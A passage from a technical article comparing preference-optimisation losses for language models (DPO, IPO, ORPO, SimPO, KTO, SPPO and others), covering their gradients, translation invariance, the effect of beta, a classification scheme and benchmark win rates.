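| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1 + e^{-\beta\rho})$ | $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)$ | Nowhere, but it fades |
| Squared (IPO) | $(\beta\rho - 1)^2$ | $2\beta(\beta\rho - 1)$ | At $\rho = 1/\beta$, then it reverses |
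| Hinge (SLiC-type) | $\max(0, 1 - \beta\rho)$ | $-\beta$ below $1/\beta$, 0 above | At $\rho = 1/\beta$ |
| Exponential | $e^{-\beta\rho}$ | $-\beta e^{-\beta\rho}$ | Nowhere, but it fades |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0, 1 - \beta\rho)^2$ | $-2\beta\max(0, 1 - \beta\rho)$ | At $\rho = 1/\beta$ |

All five are functions of $\rho$ alone and so pass the shift test. Tang and colleagues show that the equivalence behind DPO holds for every $f$: the policy that minimises $f(\beta\rho)$ is optimal under the KL-penalised objective for the reward that minimises $f(r_w - r_l)$. This result concerns global minima, so a run that stops early may produce a different policy.

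The smooth losses behave alike at the start of training. To second order around $\rho = 0$,

$$f(\beta\rho) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\rho + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2\rho^2$$

The linear term widens the margin, and the quadratic term pulls the policy back towards the reference model. For the logistic loss, the expansion is $\log 2 - \beta\rho/2 + \beta^2\rho^2/8$. Apart from a constant, this equals half the squared loss with $\beta/2$ in place of $\beta$. So early in training DPO behaves like IPO with a weaker penalty, and their behaviour differs only as margins grow.

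Hu and colleagues widen the family by replacing the logarithm in $\rho$ with any increasing function $\mu$ of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The loss still depends on a difference between two scores, but each score is now $\mu(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. If $\mu$ is not a logarithm, adding the same amount to both log-probabilities generally changes the loss.

### Why IPO has a target

IPO stands for identity preference optimisation. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed it because DPO's penalty for leaving the reference model loses its force when judges nearly always agree. They start from a general objective,

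$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi(p(y \succ y'))\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\mu$ is now the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the first term equals the expected reward minus a constant, so the optimal policy is the one for RLHF and DPO.

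Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. If every judge prefers $y_w$, the reward gap must be infinite, and the optimal policy gives $y_l$ a probability of zero for every value of $\beta$. Unanimity is common in small samples. When 80% of people prefer an answer, three independent judges will all choose it about half the time, and if a dataset has only one judgement per pair, every pair is unanimous.

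RLHF has the same optimum in theory, but Azar and colleagues suggest that it overfits less in practice because developers regularise the reward model. The regularised model underfits, which keeps its reward gaps finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

IPO sets $\Psi(p) = p$, which cannot exceed 1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains that an unbounded reward can outweigh the KL term, and that using a bounded preference instead limits this effect. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(p(y \succ \mu)/\beta)$, where $p(y \succ \mu)$ is the probability that $y$ beats an answer drawn from $\mu$. If there are only two answers, equally common in the data, and $y_w$ wins with probability $p$, the optimal margin is $\rho = (p - \tfrac12)/\beta$, which is at most $1/(2\beta)$.

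To turn this into a loss on recorded judgements, Azar and colleagues use regression. For an ordered pair of answers, the target for the reference-relative margin is $1/\beta$ if the first answer won and 0 if it lost. Each judged pair can be taken in both orders, once with margin $\rho$ and target $1/\beta$ and once with margin $-\rho$ and target 0. The average of the two squared errors is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(\rho - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\big)^2 + \rho^2\Big] = \Big(\rho - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \text{constant}$$

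The first term on the right is the IPO loss, with derivative $2(\rho - \frac{1}{2\beta})$. A training step widens the margin when $\rho$ is below the target $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ and narrows it when $\rho$ is above, even though the label still favours $y_w$.

If many people judge a single pair and nothing else constrains the policy, $\rho$ settles at these values for $\beta = 0.1$:

| Share preferring $y_w$ | DPO | IPO |
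|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

Training to a target also has a drawback. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target is the reference model's margin plus a constant, so the constant must be large enough to overcome the reference model's mistakes. With a reference margin of −8 and a constant of 5, the IPO loss is zero when the policy's margin is −3, so the pair is still in the wrong order.

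It is less clear how much the target helps with real language models. Tang and colleagues reproduce the failure in a toy problem with three answers and consistent labels, where DPO keeps raising the probability of the best answer at any $\beta$, while the squared and hinge losses limit it. They also compare the losses on summarisation, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. With $\beta$ tuned for each loss, the peak win rates are similar, although the squared loss peaks at a $\beta$ of about 1 and most of the others at about 10. The losses also perform about equally in a second comparison, where the language model PaLM-2 judges 2,000 summaries. Tang and colleagues note that real preferences are almost never deterministic, which may be why the theoretical difference has little effect here.

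IPO's optimum also depends on which answers the developers chose to compare. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that for any fixed sampling distribution, there are preferences under which IPO fails to rank an answer first even though it beats every other answer. Suppose the reference model is uniform, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. If the three are equally common in the data, A beats a random answer 57% of the time and B does so 63% of the time (counting an answer against itself as half a win), so IPO ranks B first. If 80% of the sampled answers are A and 10% each are B and C, A wins 52% of the time and B 47%, so IPO ranks A first, although the loss on each pair has the same form. In the online version of IPO in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), the answers come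 from the model being trained, so the sampling distribution changes during training.

### Gradient weights on one pair and on many

For any loss in the family, a gradient step on one pair moves the weights along $\nabla_\theta s_w - \nabla_\theta s_l$, multiplied by $-\partial L/\partial\rho$. A positive multiplier widens the margin. The table gives the multiplier for $\beta = 0.1$.

| Loss | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 2$ | $\rho = 10$ | $\rho = 20$ |
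|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| IPO, $(\rho - 5)^2$ | 10 | 6 | −10 | −30 |
| IPO, $(\beta\rho - \tfrac12)^2$ | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| IPO, $(\beta\rho - 1)^2$ | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Hinge | 0.1 | 0.1 | Drops from 0.1 to 0 | 0 |

The three IPO rows come from different papers. Azar and colleagues use the first. The second, from the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), is the same loss multiplied by $\beta^2$, so its target is still 5. Tang and colleagues use the third, which has a target of 10. Copying a value of $\beta$ from one paper into another's code can therefore change the gradient a hundredfold or double the target.

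On a single pair, the gradients of these losses all lie along the same line and differ only in size and sometimes sign. With more pairs, the losses move the weights in different directions. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the vectors $\nabla_\theta s_w - \nabla_\theta s_l$ for two pairs, the first at $\rho = 0$ and the second at $\rho = 20$. DPO moves the weights along $0.050\,g_1 + 0.012\,g_2$, the hinge loss along $0.1\,g_1$, and the first version of IPO along $10\,g_1 - 30\,g_2$. Changing the learning rate cannot make these updates match unless $g_1$ and $g_2$ are parallel. A result about the direction of the DPO gradient on one pair therefore also holds for IPO, up to sign, but a result about the direction of a whole training run needs a separate argument.

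### Fixed offsets and mixed labels

Several variants of DPO change the curve or shift it without leaving the class. One of them penalises length. If the shared objective charges $\alpha$ for each token, the reward becomes $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and the derivation above leads to

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

This loss is R-DPO, a length-penalised form of DPO. The lengths are fixed data, so the length term only adds a constant, as the reference model does. Take $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0$. If the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the other has 100, the length term lowers the weight on the pair from 0.050 to 0.012. If the lengths are swapped, it raises the weight to 0.088. Pairs in which the longer answer won therefore have less effect on training.

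Label smoothing allows for wrong labels. It assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs are the wrong way round and mixes the two possible losses. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, lists the result under the name cDPO:

$$L = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta\rho) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta\rho), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\rho} = \beta\big(\sigma(\beta\rho) - (1-\varepsilon)\big)$$

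The loss still depends only on $\rho$, but it now has a target, as IPO does. Its derivative is zero when the predicted preference equals $1-\varepsilon$, which happens at $\rho \approx 22$ for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Above this value, training pushes $\rho$ back down, but much more weakly than in IPO. The gradient's magnitude there never exceeds $\beta\varepsilon$, which is 0.01 in this example, while IPO's grows in proportion to the overshoot.

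A loss can also use recorded confidence in a label. GAPO, another method in Kruzhilov's list, multiplies $\rho$ by $2\hat p - 1$, where $\hat p$ is the estimated probability that the label is right. A confidence of 75% halves the effective $\beta$, and a confidence of 50% removes the gradient. Since $\hat p$ comes with the data, the loss still meets the condition.

A loss can fail the condition if it includes an offset that changes with the policy. TDPO, a token-level variant of DPO, subtracts a KL correction that depends on the current model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, so its loss can change even when both completions' log-probabilities stay the same.

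### How β sets the size of the gradient

At the optimum, a smaller $\beta$ gives a policy that departs further from the reference model, because $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing. When 80% of judges prefer an answer, DPO's optimal margin is $\log 4/\beta$, or 13.9 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 139 at $\beta = 0.01$. In this role $\beta$ is a preference scale, which sets the margin that corresponds to a given strength of preference.

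But the DPO derivative, $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)$, also has $\beta$ as a factor. Kruzhilov shows that the two roles can work against each other, since a smaller $\beta$ moves the optimum further from the reference model but shortens each step towards it. In his main experiment, he trained the open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the public preference dataset HelpSteer3, using plain stochastic gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The gradients at the first step were proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. The final KL divergence from the reference model was 0.54 per token at $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.83 at $\beta = 0.002$, but at still smaller values the model barely moved.

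A simple model accounts for the peak. Suppose training on a pair effectively stops when the derivative falls below some tolerance $\delta$. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho) = \delta$ gives the margin at which it stops:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\delta} - 1\Big) \qquad \text{for } \beta > 2\delta$$

For $\beta \le 2\delta$ the gradient is within the tolerance from the start, and the policy stays at the reference model. As $\beta$ increases, the margin rises to a maximum at $\beta \approx 4.6\,\delta$ and then declines. Kruzhilov estimates $\delta$ at about 0.0006 from the same runs that the formula describes, so the predicted and observed peaks agree partly because of how $\delta$ was estimated. The shape of the curve on either side of the peak is better evidence for the formula.

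Most developers would not notice this because they usually train with AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients, so a constant factor such as $\beta$ nearly cancels. Kruzhilov calculates that the cancellation is almost complete for $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.2, the usual range. It fails when $\beta$ is tiny. In AdamW runs with $\beta$ at or below $10^{-6}$, the loss stayed close to its starting value of $\log 2$.

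Developers cannot choose $\beta$ by comparing DPO losses across its values, because the loss depends on $\beta$ and $\rho$ only through their product. A run with half the $\beta$ and twice the margin has the same loss. Kruzhilov trained one model with $\beta = 0.01$ and another with $\beta = 0.02$ and half the learning rate, again with plain gradient descent. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of answer quality, differed by about 14 percentage points.

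To fix this, he divides the loss by $\beta$ and subtracts a constant. This keeps the same minimiser and changes the weight to $\sigma(-\beta\rho)$, which starts at one half for every $\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the loss approaches $-\rho/2$, which has the same slope at every margin and no minimum. This limiting loss also meets the condition, but it was less stable in his runs than the loss with any positive $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues similarly report that the model can degenerate without DPO's weighting.

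For IPO, the relation is inverted in the form that Azar and colleagues use. The derivative of $(\rho - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$ at $\rho = 0$ is $-1/\beta$, so reducing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the target from 5 to 50 and raises the initial weight from 10 to 100. In the survey's version, $(\beta\rho - \tfrac12)^2$, the target moves in the same way, but the initial weight is $\beta$, which falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Both versions have the same minimiser, so the inversion comes from how one writes the loss. Under plain gradient descent, they need learning rates that differ by a factor of $\beta^2$ to follow the same path.

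## ORPO, SimPO and other losses that meet it only in part

Several losses compare a preferred completion with a dispreferred one, but their values change when both log-probabilities shift by the same amount. SimPO and ORPO replace the total log-probability with another score. ORPO, CPO and SLiC add a supervised term, and KTO and SPPO evaluate each completion separately.

### ORPO

ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation, teaches a model to imitate good answers and to avoid bad ones in a single stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, designed it to work without a reference model or a separate round of supervised fine-tuning. The loss uses a length-averaged likelihood, which is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities:

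$$P(y) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x)\Big)$$

Writing $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the two answers' averaged likelihoods, the full loss is

$$L = -\log P_w - \lambda \log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{P_w}{1-P_w} - \log\frac{P_l}{1-P_l}$$

The first term is the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answer. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, contrasts the log-odds of the two answers. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines features of several DPO variants, gives the loss in the same form and describes the averaging as a kind of length regularisation.

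ORPO's supervised term fails the shift test, since adding $c$ to both average log-probabilities changes it by $-c$. Using a different function of the likelihood as the score would not make the loss depend only on a score difference. When the two answers have equal likelihoods, $P_w = P_l = P$, their scores are also equal, so a loss that used only the difference would have the same value for every $P$. The ORPO loss is then $-\log P + \lambda \log 2$, which with $\lambda = 0.1$ is 0.58 at $P = 0.6$ and 2.88 at $P = 0.06$.

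Without the supervised term, ORPO is an exact function of a difference in log-odds, but still not of a difference in log-probabilities. The derivative of $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$ with respect to $\log P$ is $\frac{1}{1-P}$, so the contrast term has the gradient

$$-\nabla_\theta \log\sigma(\Delta) = -\sigma(-\Delta)\left[\frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_w}{1-P_w} - \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_l}{1-P_l}\right]$$

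Each answer has its own factor. In both rows of the table below, the preferred answer is six times as likely as the dispreferred one. The weights are the absolute values of the derivatives with respect to the two average log-probabilities, before multiplying by $\lambda$.

| $P_w$, $P_l$ | Log-probability difference | Log-odds difference | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | Weight on preferred | Weight on dispreferred |
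|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1 | 1.79 | 2.60 | 0.071 | 0.172 | 0.077 |
| 0.06, 0.01 | 1.79 | 1.84 | 0.147 | 0.145 | 0.138 |

Lowering both likelihoods tenfold doubles the contrast term and brings the two weights close together. In the first row, the preferred answer has more than twice the weight of the other. Hong and colleagues write that the factor $\frac{1}{1-P}$ amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low, but it is close to 1 at low likelihoods and reaches 10 at $P = 0.9$.

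One can separate the two differences exactly:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{P_w}{P_l} + \log\frac{1-P_l}{1-P_w}$$

The second part is close to zero when both likelihoods are small, so the log-odds difference is then almost the same as the log-probability difference. If the model has only two possible answers, each one token long, the second part can be large, but the contrast term still depends only on the logit difference. In that case $1 - P_w = P_l$, so the two parts are equal and the log-odds difference is $2(z_w - z_l)$.

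Averaging over tokens keeps the second part from being negligible, even though real completions have tiny probabilities. A 40-token answer with a total log-probability of −40 has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. If ORPO computed the odds from that probability, log-odds and log-probability would agree to 17 decimal places. It instead uses the averaged likelihood, which is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and gives a factor of 1.58.

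In practice the supervised term often outweighs the contrast. Hong and colleagues used $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their main models. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and likelihoods of 0.6 for the preferred answer and 0.1 for the dispreferred one, the supervised term has a weight of 1 on the preferred answer's average log-probability, while the contrast adds only 0.017. They also trained the open model Mistral 7B with three values of $\lambda$. At 0.1 the log-probabilities of preferred answers rose and those of dispreferred answers did not fall. At 0.5 those of preferred answers rose and those of dispreferred answers fell. At 1.0 both fell while the margin widened, as happens under DPO, so the supervised term does not always prevent this drift.

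### SimPO

SimPO, or simple preference optimisation, also averages over length and has no reference model, but it keeps log-probabilities as the score. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define the loss as

$$L = -\log\sigma(u), \qquad u = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin. *SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* reports good results with $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Because $\gamma$ is a fixed offset, it does not affect the shift test. The push to widen the margin fades beyond $\gamma$ but never reverses, whereas IPO pushes the margin back down when it exceeds the target.

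SimPO meets the condition exactly if the score is the average log-probability. In terms of total log-probabilities, the two gradients have unequal weights:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta \log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta \log\pi(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

If the preferred answer has 20 tokens and the dispreferred one 50, the weights inside the bracket of SimPO's gradient are 0.05 and 0.02. Under DPO both would be 1, and the longer answer would contribute more terms to the gradient because it has more tokens. Meng and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that DPO may exploit length.

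Unequal weights also affect any opening tokens that the two answers share. These tokens cancel from the DPO margin, but under SimPO they leave the log-probability of the shared opening multiplied by $\frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}$. If the preferred answer has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 50, this coefficient is +0.03, so the loss directly rewards a more probable opening. If the lengths are swapped, it is −0.03, and the loss penalises a more probable opening even though the preferred answer also begins with it.

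The same thing happens where the answers first diverge. For next tokens $a$ and $b$ at that position, the contribution to the difference in averages is

$$\frac{z_a}{|y_w|} - \frac{z_b}{|y_l|} - \Big(\frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\Big)\log\sum_j \exp(z_j)$$

In SimPO, the log-partition term cancels only if the answers have equal lengths. The loss therefore generally involves every logit in the vocabulary, even at this one position, where DPO gives an exact token-logit difference.

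Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that SimPO can be treated as having a uniform reference model, so leaving out the reference model is a smaller change than it looks. A uniform model gives each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary a probability of $1/V$. Every answer then has an average log-probability of $-\log V$, and the reference terms cancel. If SimPO used total log-probabilities instead of averages, the reference terms would leave a term proportional to the difference in length between the two answers.

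Length averaging made a large difference in Meng and colleagues' experiments. A Mistral 7B model trained with it had a win rate, adjusted for answer length, of 21.5% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 11.9% for the same model trained without it. In a second setup that started from an instruction-tuned model, the rates were 32.1% and 19.1%. Meng and colleagues also found that after DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs, so a wide margin in DPO's score does not guarantee that the average log-probabilities are even in the right order.

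### Other functions of the ratio, and added supervised terms

DPO's logarithm comes from the KL penalty in the objective it shares with RLHF. The loss known as f-DPO uses other measures of distance from the same mathematical family, the f-divergences. If the penalty is $\beta\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ and the optimal policy gives every answer a positive probability, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

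$$r(x,y) = \beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The prompt term cancels between two answers, as $Z(x)$ does in DPO, so the loss is a function of the difference between two values of $f'$. For the KL divergence used so far, $f'$ is a logarithm plus a constant. Swapping the two models in the KL divergence gives $f'(v) = -1/v$, where $v$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. If the ratios for the two answers are 2 and 1, the score difference is 0.5. If the policy's probabilities for both answers halve, the ratios become 1 and 0.5 and the score difference becomes 1, although the log-probability margin is unchanged. This version of f-DPO therefore meets the condition only if the score is $-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$.

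CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) and SLiC-HF, the version of SLiC for human feedback, keep log-probabilities as scores but add supervised training on the preferred answer. With $s_w$ and $s_l$ as total log-probabilities, Meng and colleagues list the losses as

$$L_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta(s_w - s_l)) - \lambda s_w$$

$$L_{\mathrm{SLiC\text{-}HF}} = \max(0,\, \delta - s_w + s_l) - \lambda s_w$$

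In both cases, the contrastive term passes the shift test but the supervised term does not. As with ORPO, choosing a different score cannot fix this.

As the margin grows, the contrastive part of CPO's gradient shrinks gradually, while SLiC-HF's drops to zero once the margin passes $\delta$. In SLiC-HF the pair then contributes only $-\lambda\nabla_\theta s_w$ to the gradient, which trains the model to imitate the preferred answer without using the dispreferred one.

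### KTO and SPPO score completions one at a time

KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, learns from answers labelled good or bad and does not need them in pairs. Write $q = \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for an answer's log-ratio, so that $\rho = q_w - q_l$. Applied to one good and one bad answer, the KTO loss is, up to a constant,

$$L = -\lambda_w\,\sigma(\beta q_w - z) - \lambda_l\,\sigma(z - \beta q_l)$$

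Here $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ are fixed weights, and $z$ is $\beta$ times an average KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Meng and colleagues print the second term with a plus sign, which is probably a misprint because it would reward the model for making the bad answer more likely.

KTO's loss compares each answer's log-ratio with the reference point $z$ rather than with the other answer's log-ratio. With $\beta = 0.1$, $z = 0$, both weights equal to 1, and log-ratios of 5 and −5, the loss is −1.245 and its derivatives with respect to the two log-ratios are equal in size. If both log-ratios fall by 20, their difference $\rho$ is still 10, but the loss rises to −1.107 and the derivative for the good answer is about twice as large as the one for the bad answer. KTO would fail the condition even without this problem, because $z$ depends on answers outside the pair.

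SPPO, or self-play preference optimisation, comes from game theory. Wu and colleagues, who proposed it in 2024, train a policy against its own previous version. They estimate how often each answer beats that version's answers, and fit the answer's log-ratio to the result by squared error. The reference model is the previous version. For an answer that always wins the target is $\eta/2$, and for one that always loses it is $-\eta/2$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the update. For such a pair the loss is

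$$L = \Big(q_w - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2 + \Big(q_l + \frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2 = \frac12(\rho - \eta)^2 + \frac12(q_w + q_l)^2$$

Expanding the squares gives the expression on the right. Its first part is half an IPO loss with target $\eta$, and it passes the shift test. The second part penalises any movement of the two log-ratios in the same direction. If both start at their targets and fall by 10, $\rho$ stays at $\eta$ but the loss rises from 0 to 200. DPO's loss would stay the same because it has no such term.

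### Opal's classification of preference losses

The number of named losses raises the question of how many are really different. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, presents an algorithm called Opal that reduces a loss to a standard form and compares it with others. Opal starts from the margin between two answers and allows three operations: adding a term to the margin, multiplying it by a weight, and passing it through a function such as the logistic loss. A loss is "reducible" if it satisfies these conditions:

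- every added term is a difference $\phi(y) - \phi(y')$ between scores of the two answers;
- the weight depends only on the prompt, not on which pair of answers is being compared;
- the function applied to the margin is strictly monotone, meaning that it always rises or always falls.

For a reducible loss, Opal merges the operations and shifts the scores so that they average to zero over all answers. For any other loss, it returns a counterexample, such as two pairs for the same prompt with different weights. Gaikwad classifies 25 of 33 methods as reducible and finds 14 distinct standard forms among them. Ten methods, including DPO, SPPO and cDPO, share one form, and SimPO and ORPO share another.

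Five of the other eight methods, including KTO and the group-based method GRPO, fail the condition on weights. In GRPO, the weight on a pair depends on the other answers sampled with it. The remaining three, including PPO-based RLHF, do not use a margin between two completions. Gaikwad labels these three irreducible but explains that they fall outside the framework rather than violating its conditions.

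Reducibility and translation invariance are different properties. ORPO's contrast satisfies all three of Opal's conditions when the score is log-odds, but it fails the shift test in log-probabilities. GAPO, which weights each pair by the recorded confidence in its label, passes the shift test but fails Opal's condition on weights. So the count of 25 does not mean that 25 losses depend only on a log-probability margin.

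Two losses with the same standard form can have different gradients. Gaikwad defines equivalence as agreement on preference orderings and optimal decisions, and warns that gradients and training outcomes can differ. Gaikwad nevertheless claims in an appendix that equivalent losses with strictly increasing functions have gradients of the same sign and the same stationary points. The proof assumes that the gradient's direction depends only on which margins are positive. But two such functions with different curves give the pairs different relative weights, so the total gradients generally point in different directions.

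#### Checking the pairwise verdicts

SPPO's published loss fits each answer to its own target, whereas DPO applies a Bradley-Terry loss to the pair. The argument that SPPO equals DPO relies on rearranging four log-probability terms, given as SPPO's margin "after simplification", into $\beta\rho$. This makes the losses equal only if SPPO also applies a Bradley-Terry loss to the pair, which the argument assumes without proof. Both methods score answers with the same log-ratios, so a given policy ranks two answers the same way under either, but their losses, gradients and minimisers differ. When the label on a pair is unanimous, SPPO has a minimum at $\rho = \eta$, while DPO keeps widening the margin.

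Gaikwad lists matching forms for SimPO and ORPO in the table of results but doesn't derive them in the text. The published losses rank answers in the same order, because the average log-probability and the log-odds both rise with $P$, but their margins differ. Moving the likelihoods from 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.06 and 0.01 leaves the SimPO loss unchanged and doubles ORPO's contrast term. ORPO also has a supervised term. Under Opal's own uniqueness theorem, two scores have the same standard form only if they differ by a constant. Apart from SimPO's factor $\beta$, these scores differ by $-\log(1-P)$, which varies with $P$.

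Gaikwad's summary of ORPO also defines the odds using the whole answer's probability, without length averaging. This definition can even rank two answers differently from the length-averaged one. Suppose one answer has a total log-probability of −30 over 20 tokens and another has −40 over 50 tokens. The first has the higher total, but the second has the higher average, −0.8 against −1.5.

Some of the other classifications conflict with the stated conditions. IPO's squared loss and the label-smoothed cDPO loss both fall and then rise, so neither is strictly monotone, but both are listed as reducible. Opal is also inconsistent about whether the shape of the loss curve matters. If it does, cDPO should be separate from DPO, because only cDPO has a finite target. If only the scores matter, IPO belongs with DPO, since both use the log-ratio. Gaikwad groups cDPO with DPO but puts IPO elsewhere.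 The classification can help identify methods worth comparing, but carrying over a result about gradients requires checking the published losses directly.

### A comparison of eight losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested how much these choices matter when every method gets the same preparation and tuning. They compared four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four that they call pointwise (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT), which push preferred answers up and dispreferred ones down independently of the gap between them. The alignment term of ASFT, the pointwise counterpart of ORPO, is $-\log P_w - \log(1 - P_l)$, where the first part depends only on the preferred answer's likelihood $P_w$ and the second only on the dispreferred answer's likelihood $P_l$.

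ORPO and ASFT were designed to run in one stage, so for the comparison Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the supervised training into a separate first stage. They also multiplied the log-odds by a coefficient $\beta$, which the original losses lack. They tested the separate stage on Llama 3.1 8B with UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

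| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, with the supervised term | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| Supervised stage first, supervised term kept in the loss | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| Supervised stage first, supervised term removed | 24.1% | 16.4% |

DPO scored 23.4% in the same setup. ORPO thus did best in the form that depends only on a difference in log-odds. An extra supervised stage was not enough by itself, since the models did slightly worse than the one-stage versions when the supervised term stayed in the loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the term is redundant because ORPO's contrast already contains $-\log P_w$:

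$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) = -\log P_w - \log(1-P_l) + \log\big[P_w(1-P_l) + P_l(1-P_w)\big]$$

The identity is correct, but it is weak evidence that the contrast has the same effect as supervised training. The loss $-\log\sigma(\log P_w - \log P_l)$ also equals $-\log P_w + \log(P_w + P_l)$, yet it does not change when both likelihoods fall by the same factor, because the second term offsets the first.

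Tuning $\beta$ brought further gains. In a larger setup, with supervised training on UltraChat followed by preference training on UltraFeedback, tuning raised the 8B model's win rate by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On summarisation with Llama 3.2 3B, as judged by GPT-4o, the gains were 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT.

For the main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each loss. These results come from an early version of their paper, which covers the Llama models. The last column shows results on ArenaHard, a set of more difficult prompts.

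| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, 3B model | AlpacaEval 2, 8B model | ArenaHard, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4% | 26.8% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2% | 28.2% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6% | 27.7% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7% | 28.3% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4% | 23.2% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3% | 23.2% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6% | 23.2% | 15.2% |
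| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6% | 20.8% | 13.5% |

With the 8B model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on both tests. On AlpacaEval 2, the pairwise losses averaged about 27.7% and the pointwise losses about 22.6%. The choice of score had a smaller and less consistent effect. ORPO and ASFT both use log-odds, but ORPO slightly beat DPO while ASFT came last. The later version of the paper reports the same separation between pairwise and pointwise losses on Mistral 7B. The separation disappears on easier and harder tasks. The 3B results above are nearly level, and in summarisation a pointwise loss, APO-Zero, had the highest win rate at 92.6%.

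Gorbatovski and colleagues check the grouping with a permutation test. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, and the actual division gives the largest gap, so $p = 1/70$, or 0.014. This is the smallest value the test can give with eight losses, so a single model and test set cannot provide stronger evidence by this method. The repetition on Mistral therefore matters more than the $p$-value.

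Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO led DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but here the lead was 0.8 points with the 8B model, within the margin of error. The two papers used different models and tuning ranges, so the later result does not refute the earlier one, but it suggests that much of the earlier lead came from the setup.

Cal-DPO gives the comparison closest to a test of translation invariance. Its loss is

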